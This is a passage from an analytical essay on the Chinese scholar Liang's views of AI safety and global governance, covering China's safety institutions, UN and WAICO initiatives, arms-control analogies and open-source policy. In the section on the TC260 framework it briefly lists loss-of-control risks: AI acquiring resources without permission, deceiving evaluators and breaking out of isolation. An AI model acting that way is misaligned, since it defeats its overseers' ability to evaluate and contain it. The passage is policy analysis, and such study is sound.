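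The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. Its founders presented it at the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that its main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Some members do run such tests, including for whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

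I-AIIG co-hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build it: Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the scientist Zeng Yi. Liang is not one of them. In his article from a few days before the Paris summit, he praised the safety institutes of five other countries and didn't mention a Chinese one.

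Official language became more direct in 2026. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo in which the American research institute collects Chinese statements in favour of coordination. At the same conference, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI presented a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier AI. According to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) ("AI enters the age of agents and safety work speeds up"), the platform tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies for five kinds of risk, including loss of control. A red line would need this sort of measurement, but a monitoring platform has no power to make a company stop.

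The most detailed official text is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued in September 2026 under the internet regulator's guidance. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. Zheng Youde reports that the risks it lists include AI acquiring resources without permission, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of isolation. The framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, nearly the same three types that Liang gave Wang two months earlier. Liang was probably following the official classification, since the framework's second version already used it.

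The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority". It is not mandatory, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law unless a binding rule covers the same conduct. The law scholar Wen Yuheng still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Liang cites the framework's successive versions as an example of small, quick steps, but he told CGTN that restrictions had to be compulsory for the risk he called uncontrollable.

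## His view of international AI governance and China's part in it

Liang set out his views on global AI governance in the February 2025 *China Daily* article in which he also warned of catastrophe. He argues that no country can manage AI's risks alone because the technology crosses borders. He credits Britain and South Korea with hosting safety summits and the United Nations with setting up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, but he thinks the resulting system lacks openness, fairness and effectiveness.

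### What he thinks is wrong

He first complains that Western countries, for ideological reasons, have formed "exclusive circles" that keep many countries out of the discussion and erode the trust a global agreement would need. He also says that much of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) lacks infrastructure, technical resources and skilled people, so AI may disrupt these countries more and leave them further behind. Finally, he says that governments compete to shape the world's standards and rules, which fragments international governance.

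The UN's 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* had already found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, as 富 (2026) recalls in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?*. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them, while only seven countries belonged to all of them. China had joined some.

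Liang's complaint about exclusion therefore covers two problems. Many poor countries are absent because they weren't invited or have few experts to send, while Western governments deliberately keep China out of certain meetings. Training and equipment would help poor countries take part, but they wouldn't get China into a meeting that Washington wants to hold without it.

China's exclusion has also been partial. Liang told CGTN in March 2024 that the AI Safety Summit in Britain "must involve China", but China had already taken part. Both China and the United States signed the declaration at the November 2023 summit, as China-US Focus notes. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that didn't include China agreed with leading companies on a plan to test new models for dangerous abilities. Liang says Western countries exclude others in the name of "so-called security", but security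 is a serious reason here, because such tests can reveal how a model might help someone build a weapon.

A stronger example for his view comes from March 2026, when Chinese scientific groups announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had cited a US sanctions list to stop certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). Such a ban depends on a scholar's institution, not on whether the paper is dangerous. In April, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued the AI governance initiative that Liang commented on. It opposes "exclusive 'small circles'", which is close to a phrase he used the year before.

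### The UN, Chinese initiatives and capacity building

Liang wants an open platform for global dialogue and an inclusive governance mechanism, both within the UN framework. He presents China's Global AI Governance Initiative, with its 11 proposals on development, security and governance, as a contribution to this. He also supports capacity building to help poorer countries use and govern AI.

He explains why capacity matters in his September 2025 interview with China Daily about the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, China's offer to share its experience of using AI across the economy. He says past industrial revolutions succeeded through the widespread adoption of new technology, not merely its invention. On this view, a country with the engineers and infrastructure to use AI can gain a great deal from it without inventing any. He adds that many AI systems learn mostly from English,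 which leaves other languages and cultures poorly represented.

He is vaguer about the Global Governance Initiative, a broader Chinese proposal for reforming international institutions. He told CGTN in October 2025 that it offers "helpful ideas and guidelines" and could help build a system that is "not about winners or losers".

None of these initiatives is binding, a weakness Liang himself criticises in the international consensus on AI. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua, the state news agency, Liang (2025) describes that consensus as "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". He then welcomes China's July 2025 action plan as the move from shared values to shared actions. But the plan, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, only calls on all parties to act, so a government can ignore all 13 of its actions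 without breaking a commitment.

Much of what Liang had asked for happened in 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Days later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. At the same time, China's state planning agency published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation, which Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets as WAICO's to-do list.

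China also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as 富 reports. That is about eight places a year for each of roughly 130 countries. It won't close the gap, but it could matter to a small country with few AI specialists in government. Another pledge is to deploy a Chinese AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries, which could save lives without any agreement on frontier AI.

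At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xue Lan presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, which found that AI development was outpacing governance in many of them and that regulatory institutions were unevenly spread, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). At the same forum, Liang introduced a series of studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport.

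He also moderated a roundtable on how China can contribute to global AI governance. All five panellists came from Tsinghua, Huawei or a Chinese vehicle-testing company, so none could speak for a country that might receive the help. They suggested practical measures: certificates for how a company manages AI, labels for generated content, safety records for cars and ways to reduce AI's environmental impact. Foreign regulators would still have to recognise the certificates and trust the test results.

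### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Liang told CGTN that countries managed to agree on some nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and asked why they couldn't do the same about possible threats from AI. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rivals can't make agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, yet they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and began limiting their missiles in 1972. They did it without sharing values. (Liang says "we could all reach an agreement", but China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.)

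The United States and China have since taken some small steps of this kind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says promises to end a two-year freeze. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without official talks. (Xiao Qian is a vice dean of I-AIIG, like Liang.)

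US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. That aim is narrower than preventing AI from escaping human control, but it reflects a fear similar to the one that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use a September session to work out how to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

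Unofficial talks continued during the freeze. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Liang's recorded part in US-China exchanges is smaller. He joined a dialogue at Georgetown University and served on the expert group for official talks on innovation.

Agreeing to talk is the easy part. A treaty on AI would face at least three difficulties that nuclear treaties mostly avoided.

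An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear arms agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and by the late 1980s their inspectors were visiting each other's bases. A trained model is a file, so it can't be seen by satellite. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips run ordinary online services, and inspectors would learn little from the count about what a model can do.

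**Private developers.** Governments owned the warheads, so they could carry out a treaty themselves. Companies build the leading AI models, and China-US Focus cites their significant role in both countries as a reason to bring industry experts into the official dialogue. This is the easiest of the three to deal with, because a government can bind its companies by law. The chemical weapons treaty already works this way, with inspectors visiting private chemical plants.

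**Copying.** A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make. By contrast, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Few people have the hardware to run it, but no treaty could recall the copies. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao) discusses distillation, another way to copy a model's abilities, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. In April 2026 the US State Department told its diplomats to raise concerns that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were doing this to American models.

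An agreement on dangerous models would have to restrict their training or release, because controlling copies afterwards is nearly impossible. Liang raised the question with CGTN of whether countries can agree. Finding terms that can be verified is harder, and he has not proposed any.

### The comparison with climate change

In the same interview, Liang said of climate change, "You can't solve this problem without China," and he thinks the same is true of AI. China emits about 30 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so cuts by other countries alone could not stop the warming. In the same way, if Chinese companies can build models near the frontier, rules that bind only Western companies leave much of the danger in place. Kimi K3 has made this argument stronger than it was in 2024.

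Liang's argument supports including China whether or not its proposals are good, and it also applies to the United States. WAICO can spread skills and equipment with 29 members or fewer, but by Liang's reasoning it can do little about loss of control unless the United States, which has the strongest models, takes part.

The climate comparison fits private developers better than the arms control one does, because companies cause much of the world's emissions and governments regulate them under national law. It works less well for verification, because officials can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but no similar statistic shows how dangerous its AI is. Harm from emissions also builds up across countries, so one country's cheating does limited damage, whereas a single dangerous model could be copied and spread everywhere.

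Climate diplomacy is also a discouraging example of the inclusive process Liang wants. Nearly every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, partly because each could choose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it, but global emissions kept rising.

His two comparisons suggest different procedures. Nuclear arms control began mostly as a bargain between two powers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave five states a privileged position, was itself an exclusive circle. A deal between Washington and Beijing looks like the more realistic way to start limiting the most powerful AI, since companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. The UN is better suited to capacity building and common standards, where poor countries have most at stake. Liang could accept this division of labour without giving up much, but he would have to admit that some small circles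 are useful.

### China, the United States and Europe

In his column for Xinhua, Liang draws a "stark contrast" between China's 2025 action plan and the one the White House had issued three days earlier. He points out that under the American plan, the United States would tighten export controls on computing power for AI, ask allies to follow them, and try to counter the influence of "specific countries" in international bodies (the American text names China). He writes that "the geopolitical undertones are unmistakable," which is a fair reading of the plan.

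His evidence for China's better intentions is weaker. He reports that the Chinese plan uses the word "global" 20 times and "international" 16 times, which shows how its drafters wanted it to sound. The two plans also have different purposes. The American plan is a set of instructions for US agencies on how to win a race, while the Chinese plan is addressed to the rest of the world. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with China's domestic technology plans, which pursue self-reliance and are just as concerned with national strength.

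In the feature that I-AIIG excerpts, Liang says China sees AI as an enabler for existing industry, and gives healthcare, energy and agriculture as examples. This describes much of Chinese policy, but it does not fully describe what Chinese companies do. The announcement of Kimi K3 "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers", according to DigiChina's account of the 2026 conference, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a reaction that a tool for improving agriculture would not have caused.

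When Liang discusses Europe, he talks more about cooperation than about the EU's AI Act. According to I-AIIG's summary, he said in April 2026 that China and Europe were highly complementary in autonomous driving and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards. Autonomous driving is a sensible place to start because cars must meet safety rules wherever they are sold, and the UN already has a regulation on automated driving systems. But commercial rivalry is also sharpest there. Three German states with large car industries have asked Berlin and the EU for more protection, according to a critical 2026 commentary on the CISS website.

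### Open source

Liang welcomed China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance because it would let more developing countries and smaller companies take part in AI innovation. He called this "a fair sharing of development opportunities" in an interview with Zhang and Chen (2025), in *China issues action plan for global AI governance*.

By April 2026 he had added the condition that open source, though it can promote inclusive innovation, requires stronger governance capacities. This condition matters because open release is hard to reconcile with his warning about uncontrollable risk. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model, anyone can remove the safeguards, so testing has to come before release. The countries that gain most from free models are often the least able to do this testing.

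Openness also doesn't guarantee the cultural diversity that Liang wants. The China Media Project, a research group, studied a chatbot in a local Ugandan language that developers had built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Much of the model's political bias remained after the developers adapted it to the language. Liang could reply that American models are biased too and that a downloadable model is at least open to correction. That is true, but some firms tried and failed to remove such bias from a DeepSeek model.

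### Does he blame only the West?

In 2024, Liang told CGTN that the United States and some Western countries were excluding others, and that this created a high risk of fragmentation. His 2025 article is more careful. It says that countries in general compete over standards, but the West is the only culprit it names, and it presents China only as part of the solution.

An obvious objection is that China divides the system too. It requires chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values, a condition few foreign developers would accept. It has also founded a new international organisation. An expert quoted by CNBC in July 2025 agreed with Liang that the United States was building a camp aimed at China, but thought "two camps" were forming.

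China's own export controls are even harder to fit into his account. In August 2020 Beijing revised its catalogue of controlled technologies and added several kinds of AI, including speech synthesis and personalised content recommendation. Companies need a government licence to export anything on the restricted list. In 2025 Liang cited American export controls as a sign of geopolitical motives, and by that standard China's controls also indicate such motives.

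The controls give Beijing leverage in a dispute with Washington, which makes them a geopolitical tool no matter who started the dispute. The best counterargument is that China was responding to American pressure. The revision came about three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and it gave Beijing a say over any sale of the app's recommendation algorithm. The controls also look milder than the American ones, because they haven't stopped Chinese companies from publishing powerful models such as Kimi K3.

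His later remarks offer a better defence because they no longer depend on the West being at fault. In October 2025 he attributed the difficulties of global governance to diverging national interests and uncertainty from rapid technical change. In April 2026, according to Digital Watch, he pointed to slow governance, widening gaps in capability and the difficulty of reaching consensus. These explanations apply to China's behaviour as well as America's. The remarks are short, and he may have adjusted them to the occasion, but they are more accurate than what he said in 2024.

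Foreign writers who mention Liang have mostly not discussed this change. Digital Watch and CADE summarise his April 2026 comments without assessing them, and the feature on US and Chinese AI uses him to present the Chinese side of a contrast. They treat him as a representative of China's position and don't compare his statements from year to year.
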